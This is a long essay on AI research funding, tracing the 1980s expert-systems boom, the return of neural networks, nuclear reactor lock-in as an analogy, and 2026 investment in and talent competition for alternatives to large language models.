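Neural networks returned during a boom in expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules, and a separate program applies them to each new case. MYCIN, for instance, helped doctors diagnose blood infections, and XCON worked out how to configure minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Companies were spending about $1 billion a year on such systems by 1985, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Symbolics and other manufacturers sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used.

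Governments invested too. Japan announced a ten-year, $850 million project in 1981. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. About 60% of the money went to industry. DARPA wanted a robotic land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

*Funding a Revolution* reports that total federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Funding for basic research nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million, even though its share of the total fell from 42% to 31%. Researchers outside applied work could therefore have had a better chance of a grant than before. But basic research could include work on expert systems, and the figures don't separate that work from research on alternatives.

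The number of neural-network researchers also grew, from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988, according to a count based on published papers that Olazaran cites. In a 1990 survey, only 18% of neural-network researchers had come from computer science, compared with 34% from electrical engineering and 19% from physical science. The expert-systems boom could hardly have crowded out people who weren't already in AI. In the patent evidence in the previous section, by contrast, more valuable inventions attracted few newcomers. Neural networks may have attracted more because researchers could try them out on an ordinary computer.

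The boom also paid for an approach that later beat the rules-based one. In the early 1970s most researchers in speech recognition tried to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, then graduate students, relied instead on the probability that particular words follow one another. They developed the idea at Carnegie Mellon University under a DARPA program that began in 1971, cost $3 million a year and ended after five years. The Bakers then moved to IBM, later to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, and in 1982 founded Dragon Systems. DARPA started funding speech research on a large scale again in 1984, under Strategic Computing, and Dragon won the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program that could recognize 23,000 words of continuous speech.

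The National Research Council concludes from this history that funders should support competing approaches, because nobody could have predicted which would win. That is reasonable, but speech recognition also had the advantage of a clear way to compare methods. DARPA ran annual tests on common material, so researchers could show that an unfashionable method worked. The same tests may have narrowed research later, since everyone quickly adopted whatever had scored best.

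The commercial boom ended in the late 1980s. Expert systems gave unreliable answers to problems their rules barely covered, couldn't learn, and were expensive to maintain. The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987 as general-purpose workstations from Sun and others overtook them at a much lower price. None of the four best-known companies specializing in expert systems still exists. Senator thinks that AI scientists made things worse during the boom by acting as though they could choose among sponsors, which probably put some sponsors off.

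The bust gave alternatives little opportunity. Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, became fashionable around 1990, and statistical learning began to spread. But funders tended to prefer specific applications to general approaches, and some researchers avoided the term "AI" in their proposals. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

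Disappointment with expert systems may even have cost neural networks money. In 1988 the *DARPA Neural Network Study* proposed an eight-year program costing $390 million. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of $49 million. A journalist at *EE Times* attributed the caution to the $500 million that DARPA had put into AI over the previous decade. That was one reporter's interpretation, and the weak theory behind neural networks would have been reason enough for caution. Still, funders who are disappointed by one kind of AI may well become wary of all kinds.

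### Patient money, video games and ImageNet

Neural networks fell out of fashion again during the 1990s. Networks with many layers were slow and hard to train, and on the small datasets of the time, other statistical methods often did as well or better. Some work continued in companies such as AT&T, where Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had trained a network to read handwritten postal codes in 1989.

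One of the most loyal supporters was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different universities for years at a time. It had helped attract Hinton to the University of Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a program on neural computation and perception, which Hinton led and which included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal. CIFAR contributed a modest amount, much of it spent on meetings, but the program gave members of an unpopular field colleagues who took their work seriously. Such support is close to the policy that Acemoglu's model supports, since it pays people to keep working on a technology with no immediate market.

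Hinton's group also needed a great deal of computing power, which it got from graphics chips developed for video games. A graphics chip draws a scene by doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and a neural network needs similar arithmetic for its connections. Gamers had bought enough of these chips to finance rapid improvements. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its graphics chips for other calculations.

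The third ingredient was data. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected millions of photographs from the internet and paid online workers to label them. From 2010, their collection, ImageNet, was the basis of an annual contest. Each entrant trained a program on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then tested it on new pictures. The program got five guesses at each picture's category, and made an error if none was right. The winner's error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011.

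Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and got an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next-best team. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that training took five or six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for roughly $500 each. Most computer-vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years, and Google bought the three men's new company in 2013.

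The boom that helped neural networks most was in a different industry, video games. Gamers weren't competing for the same researchers, and their money made graphics chips better and cheaper. Companies that grew up with the internet had also filled it with pictures. CIFAR probably kept the research community together, but it's hard to say how much longer the breakthrough would have taken without it, since LeCun and Hinton had already worked on neural networks through earlier periods of neglect. Computer-vision researchers who used other methods also deserve some credit, because they had accepted a contest that any method could win.

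### Light-water reactors

The standard example of lock-in outside AI comes from nuclear power. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat and, in most designs, a moderator to slow neutrons so the chain reaction continues. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its early competitors included heavy-water reactors, which use water whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, and gas-cooled reactors with a graphite moderator.

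Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, applied Arthur's model of early leads to the history of reactor design. The US Navy wanted a reactor for submarines, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear program, chose light water before all the studies of alternatives were finished. When the government decided to build a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, Rickover proposed a light-water design from a postponed aircraft-carrier project. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research first but was overruled. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction, and the two main manufacturers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or begun eight civilian reactors.

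The companies then tried to turn this lead into a market by offering some early plants at a fixed price and agreeing to pay for any cost overruns themselves. For its Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below what the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. US utilities ordered 13 plants between 1962 and 1965. Much of this demand depended on promises about the future. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the reactors on order averaged 926 megawatts.

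Experience made each new plant cheaper, at least at first. Cowan cites an estimate that completing one plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. The US government also subsidized reactors abroad, but only types already tested in the United States. European countries took the American orders as a sign that light water reactors worked, and Europe's choice could in turn reassure American utilities. France eventually abandoned its own gas-cooled design.

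The boom clearly hurt the alternatives, but it's less clear that the wrong design won. Cowan calls light water inferior and notes that heavy-water reactors had a better operating record up to 1987. The gap narrows when each country is given equal weight, and neither comparison adjusts for differences in regulation. Cost studies from the 1950s didn't show that light water was a bad choice either. One from 1954 estimated 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for one kind of light-water reactor, 0.65 for a fast breeder and 1.03 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor, but its author warned that even the largest of these differences might be within the margin of error. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees with Cowan that light water wasn't an obvious choice, since in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate.

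More than half a century later, light-water reactors are still the most common. The two main types made up about 85% of the world's 438 operable reactors in October 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy*. Heavy-water reactors made up 11%, largely because Canada developed its own design and kept building it. A determined public funder can therefore keep an alternative in commercial use for decades without making it the dominant design. However, the association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that the number of heavy-water reactors has declined in recent years, while the leading light-water type continues to gain.

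One of the losing designs may now get another chance. On November 9, 2026, US regulators issued their first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly six decades (Sonal Patel, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*, 2026). X-energy, a start-up, plans to build four of these reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas by the early 2030s. Canary Media's *With federal funding windfall, X-energy advances small nuclear reactor* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has said it will give the company $1 billion and that Amazon is a backer. Udinmwen (2026), in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, also mentions a $500 million investment and a deal to buy five gigawatts of capacity. Since Amazon needs electricity for its data centers, the AI boom is helping to pay for a reactor type that lost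 out in the 1960s. But no small modular reactor operates commercially in the United States yet, and the first such project with an approved design was canceled in 2023.

### Do neglected ideas always come back?

The comeback of neural networks is weak evidence that today's neglected approaches to AI will also recover. Researchers dismissed neural networks twice before the idea came to dominate AI, and people who work on alternatives to LLMs often take comfort from that history. But generalizing from it is survivorship bias, because neural networks are famous for having come back, and few people write histories of ideas that didn't. If 20 approaches lose their funding and two return, someone who remembers only those two will conclude that neglected ideas always return, when the actual rate is 10%.

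A fairer test uses a list of approaches drawn up before the outcome was known. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 1996 AI textbook in which the philosopher Andy Clark named symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life as the three main approaches to AI. Researchers in artificial life studied, among other things, self-copying programs that mutated and competed for a computer's memory. Neural networks won, though symbolic methods are still useful, often as parts of other software. Artificial life has not returned as a leading approach, although evolutionary search, which Clark counted as part of it, remains a common tool.

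Cowan mentions a similar list for nuclear power, a 1957 comparison of seven reactor designs, two of which were light-water reactors. Of the other five, only the gas-cooled graphite reactor appears among the types in the World Nuclear Association's 2025 figures, at about 2% of the fleet. The four missing designs include one with fuel dissolved in liquid metal and one that used an organic liquid as coolant. The two lists show that a rival's return is far from guaranteed, but they are too short to establish how often rival approaches to AI would return.

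An idea can also return without the hardware it was first built on. Modern neural networks kept Rosenblatt's idea of learning by adjusting connections, but they have many layers, train by back-propagation and run on digital chips. His partly analog hardware went out of use. Likewise, Lisp machines disappeared, while some of the ideas behind Lisp passed into Java and other programming languages. If program search or spiking networks come back, they may do so as components of a system that also contains a large neural network.

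But an idea that never returned may still have been good. If lock-in is real, some good technologies never recover, and there will be little evidence of what they could have done. A funder can't simply trust the people who believe in an idea, either. Denicoff recalled that researchers had often told him they would have succeeded with "just one more million dollars". Some of them may have been right, but he couldn't fund them all to find out.

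### How the present boom differs

The LLM boom is far larger than its predecessors. Senator compares the about $1 billion that companies spent on expert systems in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. That is more than an 80-fold increase after inflation. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes acquisitions and covers all of AI, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference.

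The source of the money has changed too. By one estimate that Olazaran cites, DARPA supplied about 75% of US funding for AI between 1964 and 1974. If its program managers disliked an approach, a researcher had few other sources of funding. Today there are many private investors, and an unconventional founder needs to convince only one or two of them. But many of these investors hold shares in the same few companies, so a fall in AI stocks like the one in late 2026 could leave them all with less to spend at the same time. Neuroscience and psychology protected neural network research from changes in AI funding in the 1970s, but an alternative to large language models that depends on venture capital has no such protection.

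LLMs are also much more useful than expert systems were. An expert system could do one narrow task, and its owner had to keep rewriting the rules as the business changed. An LLM can handle thousands of tasks without new rules for each. According to figures Senator cites, 78% of organizations used AI for at least one function in 2024. Senator also mentions a finding that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing, which resembles the expert-system failures of the 1980s. But those pilots may have failed only because the companies didn't know how to use the technology, and the models have improved considerably since then.

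Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end. In "disillusionment" the technology fails to deliver and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. In "realism" expectations come down gradually, and the technology becomes one tool among many. In "explosion" it meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did after a crash. Disillusionment is less likely now than in 1987 because LLMs are useful, so advocates of other approaches can't count on LLMs failing as expert systems did. A financial crash is still possible, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works. Judging by the late 1980s, such a crash would probably hurt other kinds of AI as well.

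Finally, it now costs more to challenge the leading approach. In 2012 three researchers won the ImageNet computer vision contest with about $1,000 worth of graphics cards, and patient funders like CIFAR could afford to support such researchers for years. A new approach can still show promise on small problems for little money. But a system that competes with a leading LLM on the full range of tasks may need hundreds of millions of dollars for training alone, unless it learns far more efficiently. Few charities or university departments can pay that much, so the most ambitious alternatives increasingly depend on the same investors and technology companies that finance LLMs.

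## How much money reaches the alternatives?

In 2026 investors have put about $3.5 billion into five labs that work on approaches other than LLMs, and about a hundred times as much into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sides of the argument can cite the $3.5 billion, because it is large for such labs by the standards of 2021 but tiny compared with the investment in the LLM companies.

### How much the LLM companies raise

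*Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports figures from Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding. Start-ups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $440 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic took $217 billion of it, or 43%. Most of that came from two rounds. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion, according to *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

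Elon Musk's xAI also raised a large sum, though probably no more than about $43 billion. Huxiu cites an estimate from PitchBook, another data company, that five deals took 73% of the $267 billion US start-ups raised in the first quarter, or about $195 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion of that and Anthropic about $30 billion, which leaves about $43 billion for xAI, the self-driving company Waymo and the data company Databricks combined.

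No third-quarter round came close to these in size. Start-ups raised $159 billion, 25% less than in the second quarter, and AI companies took $102 billion of it, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). AI's share fell from more than 70% to 64%. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more each, so the money spread from a few very large companies to a larger group of well-funded firms.

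In November Anthropic raised $119.5 billion through its first public sale of shares and a private sale to other companies (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI raised another $15 billion privately the same month (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). That brings the amount the two companies raised in 2026 to about $350 billion.

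LLM companies also earn money from customers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. In 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will also spend more than $600 billion on capital projects, mainly data centers.

### The labs that bet on something else

The largest sum went to Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its founder, David Silver, led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind and wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company's $1.1 billion seed round was the largest ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. A seed round, a company's first significant funding, is usually a few million dollars.

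Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta. Its world models predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, builds models of three-dimensional space, and Odyssey generates simulated environments that respond to a user's actions. Embo is the newest of the five. In its announcement, Embo (2026) described a "robot brain" that learns from internet video, then practices in scenes it generates.

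The table lists what each of these labs raised in 2026, followed by two rounds that were still open when the press reported them.

| Lab | Date in 2026 | Sum | Valuation | Some of the backers | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | February | About $1 billion | Not announced | Autodesk, AMD, Nvidia | Models of 3D space |
| AMI Labs | March | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the round | Cathay Innovation, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia | World models |
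| Ineffable Intelligence | April | $1.1 billion | About $5 billion | Sequoia, Flying Fish, Nvidia | Reinforcement learning |
| Odyssey | June | $310 million | $1.45 billion | Natural Capital, Amazon, AMD, Nvidia | World models |
| Embo | November | $110 million | Not announced | Andreessen Horowitz, Khosla Ventures, Nvidia | World models for robots |
| **Total** | | **About $3.55 billion** | | | |
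| Psibot | July, close to a deal | Nearly $100 million | $1.48 billion | Chery, Lens Technology | World models for robots |
| Emulate | September, in talks | Up to $700 million | $3 billion to $3.7 billion before the round | Index Ventures, Lightspeed | World models |

Three former members of DeepMind's world-model team founded Emulate in August. A month later they were negotiating for up to $700 million, though the terms could still change (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Psibot, a two-year-old company in Shanghai, has raised about $300 million in all (Dina, 2026, *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*). If both rounds closed in full, the total would be about $4.35 billion.

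Two of the best-known critics of LLMs aren't in the table because there is no reliable funding figure for their labs. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, left the start-up Keen Technologies in July to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. François Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to work on program search. Neither approach obviously needs a billion dollars at this stage, so a low figure could mean that investors are neglecting these labs or only that the labs need little money.

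Companies working on nearby alternatives have raised less than the world-model labs. Liquid AI, which mixes attention with other kinds of layers, raised $250 million in December 2024 in a round led by AMD. Cartesia, whose co-founder Albert Gu co-invented Mamba, raised $100 million in 2025 and sells speech software. Inception Labs raised $50 million that year for its diffusion language models. These sums understate the support for such designs, because LLM developers pay for much of the work themselves, as Alibaba does when it puts recurrent layers into a Qwen model.

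### One dollar in a hundred

In the first half of 2026, World Labs, AMI Labs, Ineffable and Odyssey raised about $3.44 billion, which is 1.6% of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the same months. Over the year to early December, with Anthropic's share sale and Embo included, the figure is about 1%.

The list of labs is incomplete and leaves out, for instance, Decart, which makes interactive video models. Adding a few companies of that size would make little difference, since the alternatives would need $35 billion to reach even a tenth of the LLM figure. How companies are classified matters far more. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $5 billion in the third quarter, according to International Business Times. It has revealed little about its methods, but counting it as an alternative would more than double the total, to $8.55 billion.

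Kahn groups Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence among the "neolabs", research-first start-ups that raise large sums before they have a product. Thinking Machines is also a neolab, but its first product was a tool for fine-tuning LLMs. Counting all neolab funding as money for alternatives would therefore give far too high a figure.

Robotics makes the boundary even harder to draw. International Business Times reports that robotics companies raised at least $10 billion in the third quarter. Some of that belongs in the total, because systems that learn from video and robot actions count as distant alternatives, but much of it pays for motors, factories and staff who install the machines. If a third of the money went into those learning systems, they would have received nearly as much in three months as the five labs' total for the whole year.

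The LLM side of the ratio has problems too. Data centers also run web search, advertising and ordinary business software, and world-model companies rent space in them. LLM companies spend most of the money they raise on computing, and much of that computing is used to answer customers' questions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much it spends on research into new methods, but if, for illustration, they spent a tenth of their $350 billion on it, the gap in research money would be about ten to one.

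Headline sums can also differ from the cash a company receives. When Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, it committed $15 billion at the start and made the other $35 billion conditional. A start-up's investors may likewise pay in installments. Some of the money returns to the investor. Odyssey's funding came with a deal that made Amazon its preferred cloud provider, according to *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026).

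### Before 2022

Before the boom, Google paid for much of the most ambitious work on distant alternatives, and start-ups paid for little of it. DeepMind, Google's lab, was then best known for reinforcement learning and cost about £780 million (roughly $1 billion) to run in 2020. Only part of that sum went to alternatives, because DeepMind also worked on protein folding, language and products for Google. Independent labs had much less money. Keen Technologies, which Sutton later joined, raised $20 million in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. Ineffable later raised 55 times as much in its first round.

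If the five labs spend their $3.55 billion over three years, that is about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly what DeepMind alone spent in 2020 after adjusting for inflation. The new labs could therefore represent a large increase in funding for alternatives or hardly any, depending on how much of DeepMind's 2020 budget Google has since moved to LLMs.

The share of AI funding that goes to alternatives to LLMs has almost certainly fallen. In 2019 Microsoft promised $1 billion over several years to OpenAI, which was then also working on reinforcement learning. That was the largest investment in OpenAI at the time, and a single lab with many projects outside language was spending about as much in a year. Today, nothing outside LLMs comes close to matching the largest investments in LLM companies.

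### What Google and Meta still pay for

Neither Google nor Meta publishes a budget for exploratory AI research, so outsiders have to infer it from what the companies release and which researchers leave. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in 2023 and gave the combined group the job of building Gemini, its family of LLMs. The group still worked on other approaches, and in 2025 it presented Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D environments from a text description. But Jack Parker-Holder, one of the main researchers on Genie 3, is now a founder of Emulate, and Silver left for Ineffable.

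These departures mean that the start-up totals can overstate the new money. Google used to pay Silver and his colleagues and cover their computing. Suppose it spent $100 million a year on a team that then leaves and spends $300 million a year at a start-up. If Google doesn't replace the team, total spending on such research rises by $200 million a year, not $300 million. If Google spends the same amount on successors, the total rises by the full $300 million.

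Meta's commitment to alternatives seems to have weakened. It released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learns from video, in June 2025. Four months later it cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, the research lab LeCun had started in 2013. LeCun left soon afterward. Meta was spending heavily on a new LLM team at the time, which makes this one of the clearer cases of a company turning from one kind of AI to another. But LeCun then raised $1.03 billion elsewhere, so it is hard to call the change a loss to the field.

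The executives' beliefs suggest that their companies will give the alternatives little support. A company that expects to reach AGI within two or three years by improving LLMs has little reason to fund a project that would take five years to show results. This is a commercial case of Acemoglu's problem of late payoffs. A few such projects may survive as a hedge, but they have to compete for chips with models that customers are waiting to use.

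### Public money

Governments are well suited to fund work that is too slow or too strange for investors, but they spend modest sums on it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has said it spends more than $700 million a year on AI research, which includes LLMs and the use of AI in other sciences as well as every other kind of AI. Each of its national AI research institutes typically gets about $20 million over five years, less than 2% of Ineffable's seed round.

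Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has a £42 million program to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold through different hardware and methods. Europe's Human Brain Project cost €607 million over the ten years to 2023. The project was mostly neuroscience, but it also built two large brain-inspired computers that run spiking networks. European governments don't consistently favor alternatives, since the European Union also supports OpenEuroLLM, a €37 million project to build open language models for European languages.

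Public grants hardly matter for world models, which receive billions from investors. Grants may be the main support for spiking networks and unusual learning rules, as neuroscience grants were for neural networks in the 1970s. Approaches with neither investors nor a suitable grant program are the most likely to be neglected. They are also the hardest to find in funding data, which doesn't include labs that were never founded.

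### Did the boom cause these rounds?

If the LLM boom paid for these labs, many of their investors should have made their money from LLMs or invested because LLMs succeeded. The list of backers fits that well. Nvidia, whose profits come largely from chips for LLMs, has invested in all five labs counted in the total. *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (The Irish Times, 2026) lists the investment arms of both Nvidia and AMD among Odyssey's backers. Huxiu reports that Nvidia bought more than $40 billion of stakes in AI companies in the first four months of 2026. The five labs' rounds together raised less than a tenth of that.

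Amazon and Alphabet also gain from LLMs. Each holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun. Amazon and GV, Alphabet's venture arm, both backed Odyssey. Several venture firms have also invested in LLM companies. Khosla Ventures, one of Embo's backers, invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Lightspeed, which is set to co-lead Emulate's round, led a round for Anthropic in 2025.

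Chip and cloud companies have a motive to fund alternatives because they want customers who need a lot of computing, whether or not those customers build LLMs. Ron Diamant, a vice president at Amazon, told Dotson that world models are among the most demanding workloads in AI and that Amazon's Trainium chip suits them. Nvidia has more to gain from a world model that needs tens of thousands of chips than it would from an agent that runs on 20 watts. Money from the boom may therefore go mostly to alternatives that, like LLMs, need a lot of computing.

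The founders' pitches also depend on the history of LLMs. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, talks about reaching the "GPT-3 moment" for world models. Psibot's founder, Viktor Wang, expects a GPT-2 moment for robots in about two years. Embo plans to train on internet video, fine-tune on robot data and finish with reinforcement learning, much the same sequence developers use for LLMs. Investors need less persuading to fund such a plan when they have already seen one work.

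A comparison with 2021 supports this reading. Venture capital was plentiful that year, interest rates were very low and ChatGPT didn't exist. If surplus money were enough, labs like these should have raised large sums then. Self-driving companies did (Waymo alone raised $2.5 billion in June 2021), but they were selling a recognizable product. No independent lab with a general theory of intelligence and nothing to sell seems to have raised a first round of $1 billion that year. Investors have probably since come to believe that such research could be profitable, and LLMs are the most likely reason.

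Some of the money would have come without the boom. Chery makes cars and Lens Technology makes parts for phones and cars, so both could use Psibot's robots with or without chatbots. Autodesk makes software for designing buildings and machines, so it has its own reasons to want a model of 3D space. Silver and LeCun were famous before ChatGPT, and world models had improved by 2026, partly through research that began before the boom. An investor might have backed them in a quieter market, though perhaps with $100 million instead of $1 billion.

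The boom could still have crowded out alternatives if LLM companies absorbed money that alternatives would otherwise have received. Suppose the whole $3.55 billion exists only because of the boom. Alternatives would then have lost funding overall if more than about 1% of the $350 billion that went to OpenAI and Anthropic would have gone to alternatives without the boom. If only half of the $3.55 billion exists because of the boom, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Even 1% may be more than alternatives would have received, because most buyers of Anthropic shares wanted part of a fast-growing business, and their next choice was probably another large company or a bond rather than a lab with no sales.

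On balance, the funding evidence favors spillover for world models and reinforcement learning, but not for program search or spiking networks. There are also signs that small, unusual projects have a harder time than before. Rounds of at least $100 million took 87.5% of US venture money in the first half of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). Worldwide, investors made far fewer deals even as total funding rose (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). Those figures cover every industry, and giant rounds inflate the percentage without taking money from small ones. The fall in the number of deals is more worrying, because an unknown researcher with an odd idea usually starts with a small deal.

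### If the money dries up

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and prices in private deals also came under pressure. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.43 trillion, but PitchBook's estimate was closer to $1 trillion (PitchBook, *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy*, 2026). In October OpenAI lowered its target to $1.25 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) described Anthropic's share sale as a test of whether investors still believed in AI, given their worries about spending, debt and regulation.

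The market passed that test. Anthropic's shares sold for $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, but the resulting valuation of about $1.5 trillion was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Embo announced its $110 million round on November 23, after the worst of that month's early falls. It may have agreed the terms before them, so the round is only weak evidence that investors were still willing to invest. So far, prices have corrected but funding for alternatives hasn't stopped.

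A deeper fall would hurt labs at different times. A lab that has already received its money can keep working. If Ineffable spent $250 million a year, its seed round would last more than four years. A lab that gets its money in installments has less protection, and one that is still negotiating, as Emulate was in September, has none.

Well-funded labs would run into trouble when they needed to raise more money. The last venture boom gives a rough idea of how much prices can fall. Shares in US companies that last raised money in 2021 now sell for 59.1% less than the price of that round, according to Dina. The same discount would reduce Ineffable's valuation from $5.1 billion to about $2.1 billion. To raise another $1.1 billion, it would then have to give new investors about 35% of the company, compared with about 18% at the old price. Its present owners might prefer to sell the company or reduce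 its ambitions.

All five labs also share an investor, Nvidia. If demand for LLM chips fell, Nvidia would have less to invest and less reason to cultivate new customers. Jensen Huang left as its chief executive in November, and his successor may have different priorities. Few AI start-ups could easily replace corporate investment, since deals that included corporate investors made up 87.9% of the value of US AI funding, according to Huxiu.

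Some start-ups can keep going by selling themselves to a larger company. World Labs (2026) announced in September that it had agreed to join AMD, where Li will become chief scientist. It said it needed to grow and to work more closely with hardware, but gave no price. In October, Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, and Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection, which develops open-weight LLMs. PitchBook expects AI start-ups to be sold more often than they go public. AMD can support World Labs through years without profit, but it can also redirect the team to work that helps sell chips, as Google could redirect DeepMind. If AMD's share price fell far enough, it could easily cut a research group with no sales.

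A bust would also make some things cheaper. The Milwaukee Sun reports concern that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several data-center developers. Developers in trouble might rent out their chips at a steep discount, and LLM companies might lay off engineers. If the price of computing halved, a lab that spends half its budget on computing would see its total costs fall by a quarter, and its remaining money would last a third longer. Such a lab would benefit most if it had raised its money just before the crash, as Ineffable and AMI Labs may have done in the spring of 2026.

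Labs that hadn't yet raised money would gain much less from cheap chips. Disappointment with expert systems may have made DARPA cautious about neural networks in 1988, and investors who lost money on LLMs could become similarly cautious about anyone promising a different route to AGI. Public funders could make up for some of the lost investment. A program the size of ARIA's could support dozens of small projects for years, though it couldn't sustain even one lab of Ineffable's size for long.

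## Has the boom drawn researchers away from other approaches?

Labs that work on alternatives to LLMs have to compete for researchers with LLM companies that pay extremely well. Most data on AI researchers record whether they work at a university or a company, which doesn't reliably show whether they work on LLMs. Before 2022, companies such as Google paid for much of the work on alternatives, so a researcher who left a university for a company didn't necessarily stop working on them.

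### From universities to companies

Researchers were leaving universities for companies long before ChatGPT. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described the trend in a 2023 article in Science, which Eastwood summarizes in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. About 70% of people with a PhD in AI were taking jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Companies built 96% of the largest models, and their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones, a rough measure of the gap in computing power.

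The trend among new PhDs has since reversed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has figures for the United States and Canada up to 2024. Among graduates who went to companies, universities or government, the share choosing companies fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The number hired by companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number hired by universities rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of a brain drain. However, the figures don't show how many of the university jobs are permanent, or what the graduates work on.

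Companies still produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to United Nations University, although "notable" is a looser category than "largest". They also have far more computing power. Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight LLMs, agreed to pay $150 million a month for chips in one of SpaceX's data centers, Axios reports. That is $1.8 billion a year, more than twice what the US National Science Foundation says it spends on all AI research.

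*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of who leaves academia, matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers with US employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The proportion of academics who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. A department that hired nobody would lose about 20% of its AI researchers in a decade at the lower rate and about 29% at the higher rate. Some come back, but about 70% of those who leave are still in industry five years later.

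These data end in 2021, so the LLM boom can't explain them. The transformer, published in 2017, might explain a little. After that year, researchers under 40 became more likely to leave for large, established companies (3.8% a year, up from 2.6%), while moves to other companies stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that the large companies had the data and computers to exploit the new design. The timing fits, but big technology companies were also expanding in many other directions in those years.

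### What the companies pay

In 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 in universities, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Both figures are in 2015 dollars, and the industry figure excludes stock options that employees hadn't yet used. In 2001 the gap was about $300,000.

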